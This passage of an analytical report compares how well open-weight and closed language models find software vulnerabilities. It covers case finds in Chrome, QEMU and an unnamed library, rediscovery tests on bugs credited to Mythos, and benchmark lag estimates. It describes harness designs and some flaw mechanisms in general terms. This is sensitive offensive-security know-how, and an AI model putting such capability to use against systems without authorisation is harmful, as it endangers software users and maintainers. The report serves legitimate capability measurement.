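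GLM 5.1 used far more tokens than the Claude models because it needed more rounds of work, but Provos puts its cost in the same range as Claude Sonnet 4.6's, at about $30 per investigation. Opus 4.6 cost about $150. At Z.ai's full input price of $1.40 per million tokens, GLM 5.1's 27 million tokens per investigation would cost about $38, before discounts for cached input and charges for output.

The 27 million is an average over five runs. Provos doesn't say how many of the five found a flaw, or whether they all searched the same library. If only one succeeded, finding the flaw took roughly as much as one investigation with Opus 4.6.

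None of this work ran on an ordinary workstation, because the smaller Qwen model that Provos tried was not capable enough. So in April 2026, anyone could download a model that could find such vulnerabilities, but far fewer people had the hardware to run it themselves.

The library's name and the maintainers' verdict are still missing. In April Provos withheld the details because coordination with maintainers and CVE assignment were still in progress, and in late June he wrote that his earlier findings remained withheld. The copy that APNIC published in August doesn't name the library either, but it repeats the April text, so it can't show whether a fix was out by then. Eight days after the original post, *orchestration, not frontier* (2026) from 0sec, which develops a similar tool, called the find "one autonomous CVE on an open-weight model". Provos had said only that CVE assignment was in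 progress, so a tracker that relied on 0sec's wording would have counted a CVE before one was public.

The evidence for the find is therefore Provos's own account, which includes a working trigger and a sanitizer result. This is good evidence of a real bug, since a program either makes the memory error or it doesn't, but weaker evidence that the library's maintainers would class it as a vulnerability.

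### Kimi K2.5 and Chrome

Another open-weight find from the same month has stronger confirmation. Lbath and colleagues report that Chrome confirmed vulnerabilities found by an agent running on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They took the result from an April 2026 paper by Liu, Shou and colleagues and gave it their highest evidence grade because an independent party had checked it.

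Chrome is also a harder target than most, because Google has fuzzed it for years and pays outsiders who find flaws in it. A new vulnerability there is probably one that earlier searches missed. Provos's library was also well tested, and it isn't clear which of the two finds came first.

Lbath and colleagues rate each result by how much of the work people still had to do. At their level A2, a model carries out steps that a person has specified. At A3, it plans and runs the whole search, but a person still prepares each target or helps when the model gets stuck. At A4, it needs no help once it has a target. A level counts only if most of the results are correct.

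On this scale the Kimi agent was the first open-weight system to reach A4 in discovery. Open-weight models had reached the lower levels earlier:

- In July 2024, Eom, Jeong and Kwon published a fuzzer for JavaScript interpreters in which a language model altered the test inputs. Lbath and colleagues rate it A2.
- In November 2025, Zhang and colleagues published a system of agents that searched firmware, the software built into devices. It reached A3 on open weights.

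The firmware result would put the first open-weight find about five months before April 2026, but the result is uncertain for two reasons. Lbath and colleagues define discovery as reporting real vulnerabilities without being pointed to them, even if someone already knew about them. They also rated the firmware system lower as an open-weight result than as a publicly available one, because other sources supported the higher rating only for publicly available systems.

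The 2024 fuzzer is not a good comparison for the vulnerabilities found in 2026, because its model was used for a narrow task inside a conventional testing tool, much like the models that wrote starting inputs for some of the AIxCC teams. Comparing it with an agent that runs its own search would make open-weight models look far more advanced in 2024 than they were. Another early open-weight result in the survey, from June 2025, involved moving existing patches between versions of a program, not discovering vulnerabilities.

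The survey may also date some open-weight finds too late. Lbath and colleagues classify a system by the access needed to use both its model and its harness, so an open-weight model inside a company's private harness doesn't count as an open-weight system. That makes sense for asking what anyone could do at a given time, but a measure of the lag between models should count such a find from the day the model made it. The survey's list of open-weight steps also omits Provos's find, even though IronCurtain is open source.

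A claim by the company Tenzai may be an example of the classification problem. Lbath and colleagues cite its October 2026 post, *An open-weight model powered the #1 HackerOne VDP research operation*. A vulnerability disclosure programme (VDP) is an organisation's standing invitation to report flaws in its systems. Organisations with programmes on HackerOne decide which reports are genuine, so a top ranking would probably involve many confirmed finds. But the claim is Tenzai's own, and Lbath and colleagues used it only to support an inferred rating.

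### GLM 5.2 and QEMU

In June Provos used IronCurtain on QEMU, widely used software that emulates computer hardware and runs virtual machines. In *Watching GLM 5.2 Escape QEMU*, Provos (2026) writes that the newer GLM 5.2 filled all eleven of the harness's agent roles. He published it on 28 June, 15 days after Z.ai released the model, according to the release date in SecureWorld's *Alert*.

Most of the post is about exploit development. The harness had "already found" several memory flaws in QEMU's emulated devices before the run that Provos describes in detail. He presents these flaws as part of the same investigation but doesn't say outright that GLM 5.2 found them. If it did, an open-weight model was finding new flaws in major software within about two weeks of its release.

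Provos describes only one flaw, which another group, Xchg Labs, had already published on 22 May. It is in a teaching device that QEMU leaves out by default. The flaws that matter for the lag are in devices that people use. Provos withheld those while he coordinated with the maintainers, so their number and severity are unknown.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro on a production codebase

The cases so far are single investigations. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) instead ran 24 combinations of model and agent software on one codebase, a gateway through which other programs send requests to language models. Its flaws were not public at the time. The researchers call it Conduit and are withholding its real name until disclosure is complete.

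Galea Curmi and Wilde used DeepSec, an open-source harness from Vercel Labs. DeepSec first uses simple patterns to pick out files that might contain a vulnerability, about 150 in Conduit. An agent then investigates those files and reports what it finds. In a separate session, the same model rechecks each finding and discards apparent false positives. Galea Curmi and Wilde also matched findings from different models that described the same flaw, reviewed the source code independently and tried to trigger the flaws in an isolated copy.

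Together the models found 265 distinct security flaws that passed this review. Even the best pair of runs with one configuration found only 60.4% of them (about 160), and 14.3% (about 38) were each found by only one model. Some cheap models found flaws that more expensive ones missed, and the strongest low-cost models found about as many as the leading closed models at roughly a tenth of the cost.

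According to Lbath and colleagues, 94.5% of the reports made with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, proved true. They concluded from this that, by October 2026, open-weight models had reached expert accuracy in finding vulnerabilities without human help.

One codebase is limited evidence for that conclusion. The percentage covers only the findings that survived the model's own recheck and excludes the flaws it missed, so a cautious model that reported only obvious flaws could score just as well. The researchers' pipeline also checked the findings, whereas Chrome's own developers judged the Kimi finds. The 265 flaws amount to nearly two per file examined, which suggests that the pipeline used a fairly generous standard. By a stricter standard such as curl's, many of them might count only as ordinary bugs.

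Conduit was probably an easier target too, because gateways for language models are a recent kind of software and its code can't have had the decades of testing that OpenSSL or curl has had. The result is good evidence that an open-weight model can search new commercial code accurately, but it isn't equal to finding a vulnerability in Chrome.

### How much the harness helped

Galea Curmi and Wilde also measured how much four of the models gained from a better harness. They first gave each model a minimal prompt asking for vulnerabilities, then detailed instructions and a map of how the program's functions call one another and how data moves between them. Their score gave more weight to severe flaws.

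| Model | Type, as the researchers describe it | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | Small open-weight model | +86% |
| GLM 5.1 | Mid-tier open-weight model | +36% |
| Composer-2.5 | Strong low-cost model | +20% |
| GPT-5.5 | Frontier model | +2% |

GPT-5.5's gain was within the normal variation between runs. GLM 5.1's score therefore rose by about a third relative to GPT-5.5's, without any change to either model. This means that a test with a simple prompt can exaggerate the gap between closed and open-weight models, though one model in each group isn't enough to show that open-weight models always benefit more.

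The security company Forescout used a single prompt to ask Kimi K2.5 to find critical flaws in OpenNDS, which runs the login pages on many public Wi-Fi networks. In five attempts, the model reported only false positives. That same spring, Liu and colleagues used the same model in an agent that found vulnerabilities the Chrome team accepted. The targets and instructions were different, but the harness probably explains much of the difference in results.

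The date of an open-weight model's first notable find depends partly on when somebody builds a good harness for it. Provos had already been improving IronCurtain with Claude before he switched to GLM 5.1. If he had started with GLM 5.1, the find might well have come later.

### Finds that belong to closed or unnamed models

Forescout reported four new vulnerabilities in OpenNDS soon after Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. It advised organisations to prepare because "our research can uncover new vulnerabilities with open models", but its results don't support that claim if "open" means open-weight.

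Claude Opus 4.6 found the first of the four vulnerabilities in one of its five runs. It affected every version of OpenNDS, and Forescout's researchers had missed it when they examined the code by hand. Two more were found with RAPTOR, an open-source harness built from Claude Code agents. An ordinary code-analysis tool had flagged both, and the agents helped separate them from 70 other alerts. Forescout found the last one with its own workflow, which is similar to RAPTOR, but doesn't name the model it used. At the time of the report, the maintainers were still working on fixes and the flaws had no CVE identifiers.

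Opus 4.6 found the new flaw in one of five runs. Five open-weight models, DeepSeek v3.2, Qwen3.5, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5, made 25 runs between them on the same code, and none found it. If each of those runs had a one in five chance of success, all 25 would fail only about 0.4% of the time. But one success in five runs gives a very rough estimate of Opus's real chance. If that chance was one in twenty, 25 runs with the same chance would all fail about 28% of the time. Two other closed models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT 5.3-codex, also missed the flaw in ten runs, so the test mainly suggests that Opus 4.6 was unusually good at this task.

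An open-weight model could have found a new vulnerability much earlier, during tests on CyberGym, a benchmark that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2025. CyberGym asks agents to write inputs that trigger known flaws. Some of these inputs also crash the repaired version of the program, which can expose an unknown flaw. noze's *GLM-5.3* reports 759 such crashes in 60 projects, 35 of which still occurred in the latest versions. After people had checked them, nine distinct zero-days remained. noze doesn't name the models that found these nine, so they don't yet show that an open-weight model found a new vulnerability in 2025.

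*SEC-bench Pro* (2026) describes two new flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that were found in much the same way. Chrome's reward programme accepted one and paid $20,000. The researchers attribute both to "our runs", which included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and open-weight models. A closed model is more likely to have found them, because the open-weight runs succeeded on too few tasks for the researchers to chart their effort.

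Galea Curmi and Wilde also used their pipeline on other open-source projects, and one of them is credited as a reporter of CVE-2026-67314 in Axios (a JavaScript library) and CVE-2026-53540 in python-multipart. They cite the CVEs as evidence that their method works, but here too, they don't link either one to a model. If an open-weight model found them, they would be among the best-confirmed new vulnerabilities from such models.

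More cases may already be in the CVE catalogue. Lbath and colleagues counted 2,290 records from the first ten months of 2026 that name an AI system or its operator as the finder. Searching those credits for Kimi, DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and other open-weight models would be an easy way to extend the list, although it would miss every vulnerability credited only to a company.

The Kimi find is the only documented open-weight case in which the model is named, it searched without human help, and the software's maintainer confirmed the vulnerability. The table gives the date each result became public because most discovery dates are unknown.

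| Published | Model | Software | Human help | Confirmed by a maintainer? | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Open-weight model in a fuzzer | JavaScript interpreters | People designed the fuzzer and the model's task | Unclear, as is whether the flaws were new | Lbath and colleagues |
| November 2025 | Open-weight model in a system of agents | Firmware | People prepared targets or helped when agents got stuck | Unclear, as is whether the flaws were new | Lbath and colleagues |
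| April 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Chrome | None during the search | Yes, by Chrome | Lbath and colleagues |
| 29 April 2026 | GLM 5.1 | Unnamed library | Provos chose the library and assessed severity with Opus 4.7 | Not publicly; coordination in progress | Provos |
| 28 June 2026 | Probably GLM 5.2 | QEMU | Provos set the task and gave approvals | Not publicly; details withheld | Provos |
| October 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and other open-weight models | Conduit | None during the search | No verdict public; the researchers' pipeline checked the flaws | Galea Curmi and Wilde |
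| October 2026 | Open-weight model used by Tenzai | Systems in HackerOne programmes | Unclear | Probably, if the claimed ranking is correct | Lbath and colleagues |

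## Controlled tests of closed and open-weight models on real code

When one model finds a new flaw, that doesn't show whether another model would have missed it. Researchers can check this with a rediscovery test, in which they restore code to its state before a known bug was fixed and ask several models to look for the bug.

Five tests published since April 2026 have included open-weight models, and four of the tests used bugs that Mythos Preview found. The testers varied widely in how much they told the models about where to look, and this had a large effect on the results. Even small open-weight models could recognise an easy flaw when given only the vulnerable function, but most models, including closed ones, missed it when given a whole file.

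Two of the bugs appear in several tests. One is in FreeBSD's code for sharing files over a network, which copies part of an incoming message into a fixed amount of memory without checking that it fits. This mistake is common, and a reader can see it in a few lines. The other, the OpenBSD flaw from 1998, is much subtler and is in the code that tracks which data has arrived over a connection. To explain it fully, a model has to notice a missing check, see that very large numbers can wrap round, and work out that the program may then use a list entry that doesn't exist.

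### The vulnerable function on its own

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave the models the most help. He isolated the vulnerable FreeBSD function, told each model what the function was for and which value came from the network, and sent a single request with no tools. All eight models found the flaw. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

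Six of the eight models are open-weight: OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 32B and Google's Gemma 4 31B. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite is closed. Fort describes Codestral 2508 only as a code model from Mistral, which has published the weights of some of its models but not others.

None of the eight was a leading closed model, so the result can't measure a gap between closed and open-weight models. It does show that the task was easy. DeepSeek R1 recognised the flaw, and it first came out in January 2025, more than a year before Mythos, so the ability to recognise such a flaw can't be what was new about Mythos.

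The OpenBSD function was much harder, even though Fort prompted the models to consider whether numbers could wrap round. GPT-OSS-120b explained the whole flaw and Kimi K2 explained most of it. The other six failed, including Qwen3 32B, which called the code "robust to such scenarios".

| Model | Type | FreeBSD flaw found | Repaired FreeBSD code judged safe | OpenBSD flaw explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
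| GPT-OSS-120b | Open-weight | Yes | 3 of 3 runs | Fully |
| Kimi K2 | Open-weight | Yes | 0 of 3 | Mostly |
| Qwen3 32B | Open-weight | Yes | 2 of 3 | No |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open-weight | Yes | 0 of 3 | No |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Open-weight | Yes | 0 of 3 | No |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open-weight | Yes | 0 of 1 | No |
| Codestral 2508 | Unclear | Yes | 1 of 3 | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Closed | Yes | Not tested | No |

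### False positives on repaired code

Fort added the results for repaired code after a reader, Chase Brower, gave GPT-OSS-20b the fixed version of the FreeBSD function and found that it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then tried the fixed version on seven of the models, and they reported a nonexistent flaw in 13 of 19 runs. Their most common argument was that a negative length could pass the new check, but the variable can't hold a negative number.

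This makes the perfect score on the original function much less impressive, because a model that called every risky-looking function vulnerable would have scored just as well. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 came close to doing that, since they reported a flaw in every run on both versions.

GPT-OSS-120b was right in all three runs, but three runs on one function are too few to call it reliable. A model that wrongly flagged the fixed code 63% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting all three right.

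False positives add up quickly in a real search. Suppose a harness sends a model 10,000 functions, ten of them vulnerable. If the model found all ten but also flagged 13 in every 19 safe functions, it would report about 6,800 false positives. The rate on ordinary code should be much lower, because the repaired function in Fort's test still looks dangerous and the prompt asked about vulnerabilities. But even a 1% rate would produce about a hundred false reports alongside the ten real ones.

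Fort reports no results on the repaired code for any leading closed model, so this can't be treated as a weakness of open-weight models in particular. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* says the public doesn't know how often Mythos flags sound code, and calls Anthropic's published examples a "highlight reel".

Fort compared many closed and open-weight models on one short code exercise that appears to contain a well-known database flaw but doesn't. DeepSeek R1 recognised this in all four runs, and GPT-OSS-20b and Kimi K2 also got it right. The closed models o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did too, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several versions of GPT got it wrong. GPT-OSS-120b, the only model with a perfect record on the repaired FreeBSD code, also failed.

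Fort concludes that skill at security work is "jagged", meaning a model can be excellent at one task and poor at a similar one. His results fit that description well, but they are weaker support for his claim that small open models acquired this particular skill first. o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came out before Kimi K2 and the GPT-OSS models. DeepSeek R1 is older than all of them, but with 671 billion parameters it is not small. The exercise is also standard, so the models had probably seen it in training.

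### One function against a whole file

Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning tools, tested five models on the same two bugs to measure how much Fort's narrowing had helped (*Needles and haystacks*, 2026). Each model searched the whole file eight times and the vulnerable function alone eight times, with a simple prompt to find the vulnerability.

Semgrep calls two of the models open-source, but only DeepSeek R1 is clearly open-weight. The other, Qwen 3.6-plus, is probably closed. Ship or Skip's product comparison, *OpenMythos vs Qwen3.6-Plus*, lists it as a free preview followed by a paid service. The comparison isn't a strong source, and a statement from Alibaba, which makes Qwen, would settle the question. Other Qwen 3.6 models can be downloaded, which may explain Semgrep's label.

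The table counts runs in which the model's main finding was the right flaw and the model explained at least part of how the flaw works. For OpenBSD, the model had to give at least two of the three parts of the explanation. The figures come from Semgrep's run-by-run tables, which differ in places from its text and totals.

| Model | Type | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function |
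|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Qwen 3.6-plus | Probably closed | 1 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open-weight | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Narrowing the search from a file to a function raised the number of successful runs from 3 of 80 to 53 of 80, a far bigger difference than the one between the best closed models and DeepSeek R1. The narrower search helped closed models as much as the open-weight one.

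Some of the zero scores include partial successes. Gemini recognised the FreeBSD flaw in all eight runs on the function but never explained the part of the mechanism that Semgrep required. In seven of its eight runs on the FreeBSD file, Opus 4.6 named a different bug before reaching the right function. A person reading any of those seven reports in full would still have learned about the real flaw.

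Semgrep's text and its run-by-run table describe DeepSeek R1's results differently. In the text, Semgrep writes that R1 missed the FreeBSD flaw in five runs on the function and returned nothing in three. The table shows that R1 partly explained the flaw in three runs, named it without an explanation in one, reported something else in one and gave an empty or refused response in three. The server hosting the model could have caused the empty responses, in which case they don't measure its skill.

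On the OpenBSD function, R1 and Opus 4.6 each gave one complete and correct explanation in eight runs. In another run, R1 described every part of the flaw but concluded that the code was safe. R1 had failed in Fort's single run. The prompts differed, but the varying results are still a good reason not to rely on one answer per model.

Eight runs is also a small sample, since a model with a 31% chance of success per run would fail all eight about 5% of the time. According to Anthropic's write-up, as quoted by the Hacker News commenter johnfn, the OpenBSD flaw came out of a thousand runs that together cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Mythos therefore didn't have to find the flaw in eight tries, but because those runs covered more than one file, its success rate on Semgrep's test can't be calculated from them.

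### Six files and no hints

*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) used more bugs and gave the models a better harness. Its six tasks covered the OpenBSD and FreeBSD flaws, one flaw in the Linux kernel and three in FFmpeg. For each task, a model received the vulnerable file (two files for FreeBSD) and tools for reading and searching the code. The prompt described the general kinds of mistakes to look for but gave no clue to the particular bug. A second run of the same model then checked each finding.

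Each of the three models tried every task three times. David and Gervais judged the results by hand and accepted a finding only if it gave the right location, cause, trigger and effect.

| Model, as labelled | Type | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Findings submitted | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 5 of 18 | 2 of 6 | 16 | $60.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 1 of 18 | 1 of 6 | 16 | $88.08 |
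| Kimi K2 | Open-weight | 0 of 18 | 0 of 6 | 21 | $3.50 |

The second label is probably wrong. The methods section gives the model's identifier as "claude-opus-4-20250514", which belongs to Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Kimi K2 was a preview version from July 2025. If the identifier is correct, the two older models did about equally badly, and only GPT-5.5, a much newer model, did clearly better. The test would then be weak evidence of how Kimi K2 compared with the Claude model available in 2026.

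Kimi K2's zero is also less decisive than it looks. Let p be its true chance of success in one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of 18 failures in a row is (1 − p)^18. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/18) ≈ 0.15.

So with 95% confidence, the true success rate could be anything up to about 15%.

But the attempts are not independent, because each bug appears three times. A model that can't understand the Linux flaw will probably fail on it in all three attempts, so the repeats add little information. GPT-5.5's results show this clustering clearly. It succeeded three times on FreeBSD and twice on one FFmpeg bug, and never on the other four tasks. In the extreme case where repeats add nothing, there are only six independent trials, and the bound becomes

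p = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.39.

The right figure is between 15% and 39%. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 28% of its attempts, which falls within that range, so the test can't firmly rule out that Kimi K2 is equally good on bugs of this kind. That is unlikely, since Kimi K2 scored lower, but six bugs are too few to measure the gap.

The FreeBSD task is more informative because it can be compared with Fort's test. Kimi K2 found the FreeBSD flaw every time Fort showed it the function. When David and Gervais gave it the two files containing the flaw, it missed the flaw in all three attempts and reported other supposed problems in the same authentication code. The prompts and perhaps the model versions differed, but Kimi K2 probably did better in Fort's test mainly because it had less code to search.

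David and Gervais found the same pattern across models. A model would settle early on a plausible problem in the right file and never reach the bug it was supposed to find. The checking stage didn't prevent this and sometimes confirmed the wrong finding.

Some of those "wrong" findings may have been real flaws. GPT-5.5 found one of the FFmpeg bugs while working on a task about another bug in the same file, and David and Gervais could recognise it only because it was also on their list. A real but unknown flaw would have counted as a failure. The test included no files known to be safe, so it can't show which model had the highest false-positive rate.

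### Nine bugs and the rest of the code

A programmer who has his own bug-hunting tool tested many more models, though less rigorously, in *Will It Mythos?*, a post on the blog "I've done some things". He gave each model one try at each of nine bugs that Anthropic had credited to Mythos. He named the vulnerable file and let the model read the rest of the project, but gave no hint about the bug. Most models used a simple harness with tools for reading and searching, while the Claude models used Claude Code.

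According to results that readers quoted in the Hacker News discussion of *Will It Mythos?*, five models tied for the highest score among those that finished, each finding four of the nine bugs. Three were closed (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and two were open-weight (DeepSeek V4 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro). GPT-5.5 Pro topped the published ranking with 50%, but only because it used up its $100 budget after attempting four bugs and found two of them.

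This is the best result for open-weight models in any of the tests on Mythos's bugs, but one run on nine bugs is too little data to separate good models from average ones. A score of four out of nine is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 14% to 79%, so the five models' true rates could easily differ by a factor of two.

The programmer later ran Gemma 4 31B several times and reported in Hacker News comments that it found four of the bugs consistently and another two occasionally. Only Mythos had found the remaining three. Gemma runs on his own machine and needs far less hardware than DeepSeek V4 or GLM 5.1. He expects the larger models would also find more bugs with several tries.

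He used Claude Opus to judge the answers because there were too many to check by hand. He thinks it was sometimes too strict with Gemma, rejecting reports that pointed to the right place and would have led a programmer to the right fix. The models also had network access, so they could have looked up the published bugs, though he saw no sign that they did.

### Access-control flaws in four codebases

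Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (August 2026) tests 23 combinations of model and harness. The models had to search whole codebases, and the test focuses on one kind of access-control flaw. A program with this flaw doesn't check who owns a record, so a user can open someone else's, for example by changing the number in a web address.

People had reviewed 275 possible flaws of this kind in four codebases and confirmed 144. Semgrep could therefore measure both precision, the share of a model's reports that were correct, and recall, the share of the known flaws that it found. A selection of the results:

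| Model | Type | Precision | Recall | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 76.5% | 38.2% | $22.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed | 78.8% | 34.5% | $3.35 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Closed | 83.3% | 29.4% | $2.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 75.0% | 24.7% | $9.38 |
| Kimi K3, on Fireworks | Open-weight | 76.3% | 24.4% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 80.0% | 23.5% | $18.60 |
| GLM 5.2 | Open-weight | 82.6% | 16.0% | $4.29 |
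| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 68.0% | 14.3% | $17.61 |
| Mythos, in Anthropic's harness | Closed | 80.0% | 13.9% | Not given |
| GLM 5.3 | Open-weight | 71.3% | 11.7% | $5.70 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open-weight | 88.9% | 6.7% | $0.17 |

The best open-weight model, Kimi K3, found about as many flaws as GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.7. Opus 5 found over 50% more. Precision was similar for closed and open-weight models, which suggests that the open-weight models' main weakness on these flaws was missing them rather than raising false alarms.

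Semgrep claims that GLM 5.2 beat Mythos on both measures, but the comparison is not fair. Semgrep could run Mythos only inside Anthropic's product, which looks for many kinds of vulnerability at once. It also used a language model to judge Mythos's findings but an automatic matching rule to judge the other models' findings.

Semgrep may not have calculated every model's recall against the same number of flaws. It says that Mythos found 20 of the 144 flaws, or 13.9%. GLM 5.2 cost $4.29 per run and $0.23 per correct finding, which implies that it found about 19 flaws. That would be 13.2% of 144, not the published 16.0%. All the published figures for GLM 5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash would fit if Semgrep had measured those models against 119 flaws. If so, GLM 5.2 found one flaw fewer than Mythos, and the two were about equal.

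The test is much more useful for comparing the other models with one another, because it contains far more code flaws to find than the tests based on Mythos's bugs and it penalises false positives. However, access-control flaws are very different from the memory errors in FreeBSD or Chrome. A model that is good at working out who should be allowed to see a record may be poor at following how a program uses memory.

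### Does the harness matter more than the model?

Fort sums up AISLE's position as "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model". He argues that a good harness picks out suspicious code before the model reads it, so a test that supplies the function gives the model roughly what it would get in practice. A team can then run cheap models on all the code, whereas with an expensive model it has to guess which parts to check.

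Semgrep replied in April that "discovery is orders of magnitude harder than verification". Recognising a flaw in the right function is weak evidence that a model could find that function among thousands. Semgrep also says that AISLE told the models how the vulnerability worked. This is a fair criticism of the OpenBSD prompt, which mentioned wrapping numbers, the part of the flaw that models most often missed. But it is too harsh for the FreeBSD prompt, which gave background about the function without describing the mistake.

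AISLE and Semgrep disagree less than it seems. Fort accepts that his results are an upper limit on how the models would do in a fully autonomous search, and Semgrep found that picking out promising code first worked better than giving models a whole file. They disagree about how hard it is to pick out that code. A harness could send every function to the model in turn. The vulnerable OpenBSD function has 179 lines in a file of 4,461, so this wouldn't cost much. But the model would then have to dismiss all the safe functions, and most of Fort's models couldn't reliably dismiss even the repaired version of a function they had just seen. AISLE's argument therefore depends on the part of the harness that removes false positives, which Fort didn't test.

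There is good evidence that harnesses strongly affect results. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports that Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, whereas the same model missed it all eight times in Semgrep's whole-file test. GPT-5.4 failed in all three of Vidoc's runs, so the set-up didn't make the task trivial. In Semgrep's August test, GPT-5.6 Sol's recall varied 6.5-fold across three harnesses. Provos's find with GLM 5.1 shows that an open-weight model can complete a whole search with a good harness.

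The choice of model still matters. With Semgrep's basic prompt, Opus 5's recall was 5.7 times that of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a difference almost as large as the one between harnesses. A more elaborate harness doesn't always help. In another Hacker News comment, the programmer behind *Will It Mythos?* says that full coding agents used more tokens than his simple harness but found no more bugs.

Semgrep reached much the same conclusion as AISLE in August, calling the harness "a bigger lever than the model". Both companies sell harnesses, so both benefit if customers believe that the harness matters most. Semgrep acknowledges this and leaves its own product out of the main ranking. Its claim is still less convincing because one of the three harnesses was its own, which it had spent time improving on this kind of task.

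Most of the tests also didn't let the models run the code, which is one of the main things a harness can do. Fort's models had no tools, and those in David and Gervais's test and *Will It Mythos?* could only read and search. The results may therefore understate the strongest models' advantage. According to SecurityWeek, XBOW found that Mythos did very well when it had both the source code and a running copy of the software, but less well with the source code alone.

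### The effect of testing on Mythos's own finds

Four of the five tests used bugs that Mythos had already found, so Mythos automatically has a perfect score on those four, which other models can match but not beat.

A hypothetical example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and Mythos and an open-weight model each find 40 of them. If the chance of one model finding a flaw doesn't depend on whether the other finds it, about 16 flaws will be found by both. A test built from Mythos's finds would then score Mythos at 100% and the open-weight model at 40%, and a test built from the open-weight model's finds would reverse those scores.

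The other models' failure to find three of the bugs in *Will It Mythos?* is therefore weak evidence that only Mythos could have found them. Nobody has published how often Mythos finds these bugs in repeated runs, and it might well miss some. A fair comparison would require rerunning Mythos with the same number of attempts as the other models, and also testing it on flaws that other models or people found first.

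The choice of bugs can also make the gap look too small. *Will It Mythos?* kept only bugs that Opus could explain when pointed to them. Its author says on Hacker News that this was so the judge could recognise a correct answer, but it removed any bug that only Mythos could understand. David and Gervais needed a public fix to check answers against, which ruled out flaws in closed-source browsers and device firmware, including many behind Anthropic's most dramatic claims.

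The bias has much less effect on comparisons that leave Mythos out. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 were both tested on bugs that Mythos had found, so neither started with an advantage. Claude models might have a slight advantage, since they probably resemble Mythos in their training and in the kinds of bugs they find.

Semgrep's August test did not rely on Mythos's finds, but its list of flaws is also incomplete. Reviewers rejected 131 of the 275 possible flaws, which suggests that the list began as the output of earlier scans. If so, it would lack any flaw those scans missed, and harnesses similar to the ones that produced it would have an advantage.

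### Old open-weight models against new closed ones

The tests from April and May also compared models of very different ages. Semgrep compared a version of DeepSeek R1 from 28 May 2025 with Opus 4.6, which came out more than eight months later. David and Gervais compared a version of Kimi K2 from July 2025 with GPT-5.5. Newer open-weight models, such as GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.5, were available by then.

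If open-weight models trail by several months, testing one that is already most of a year old roughly doubles the apparent gap. This could explain much of the difference between the spring tests and the later ones. In *Will It Mythos?*, DeepSeek V4 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro tied with the best closed models that completed the test. In Semgrep's August test, Kimi K3 matched Opus 4.7 but not Opus 5. The tasks also changed, so the improvement doesn't reflect progress in the models alone, but these two tests are the only ones of the five that compared current open-weight and closed models.

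Comparing release dates as well as scores, as AISI does in its benchmark tests, would correct for these differences in the models' ages. A rediscovery test would need to include several releases from each developer, because a newer model is not always better. For example, GLM 5.3 had lower precision and recall than GLM 5.2 in Semgrep's test, and Opus 4.8 found fewer flaws than Opus 4.7.

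## Lag estimates from cyber benchmarks

Benchmark studies from 2026 mostly put open-weight models four to eight months behind closed ones in cyber skills. Most of the tests behind these estimates start from a known flaw or a simulated network, so they measure skill at attacking systems more than skill at finding unknown flaws in source code.

### How AISI matches models

In its July 2026 study, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and averaged its success rate. It then matched open-weight models with closed models that had about the same average and counted the months between their release dates.

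The tasks cover vulnerability research and exploitation, attacks on websites, cryptography and reverse engineering (figuring out how a program works without its source code). AISI grades them by the experience a person would need. Of the 70 tasks, 18 need almost no security experience, 25 need one to three years, 19 need three to ten years and 8 need more than ten.

GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6 in its own tests, reported in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

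The lag seems to have narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

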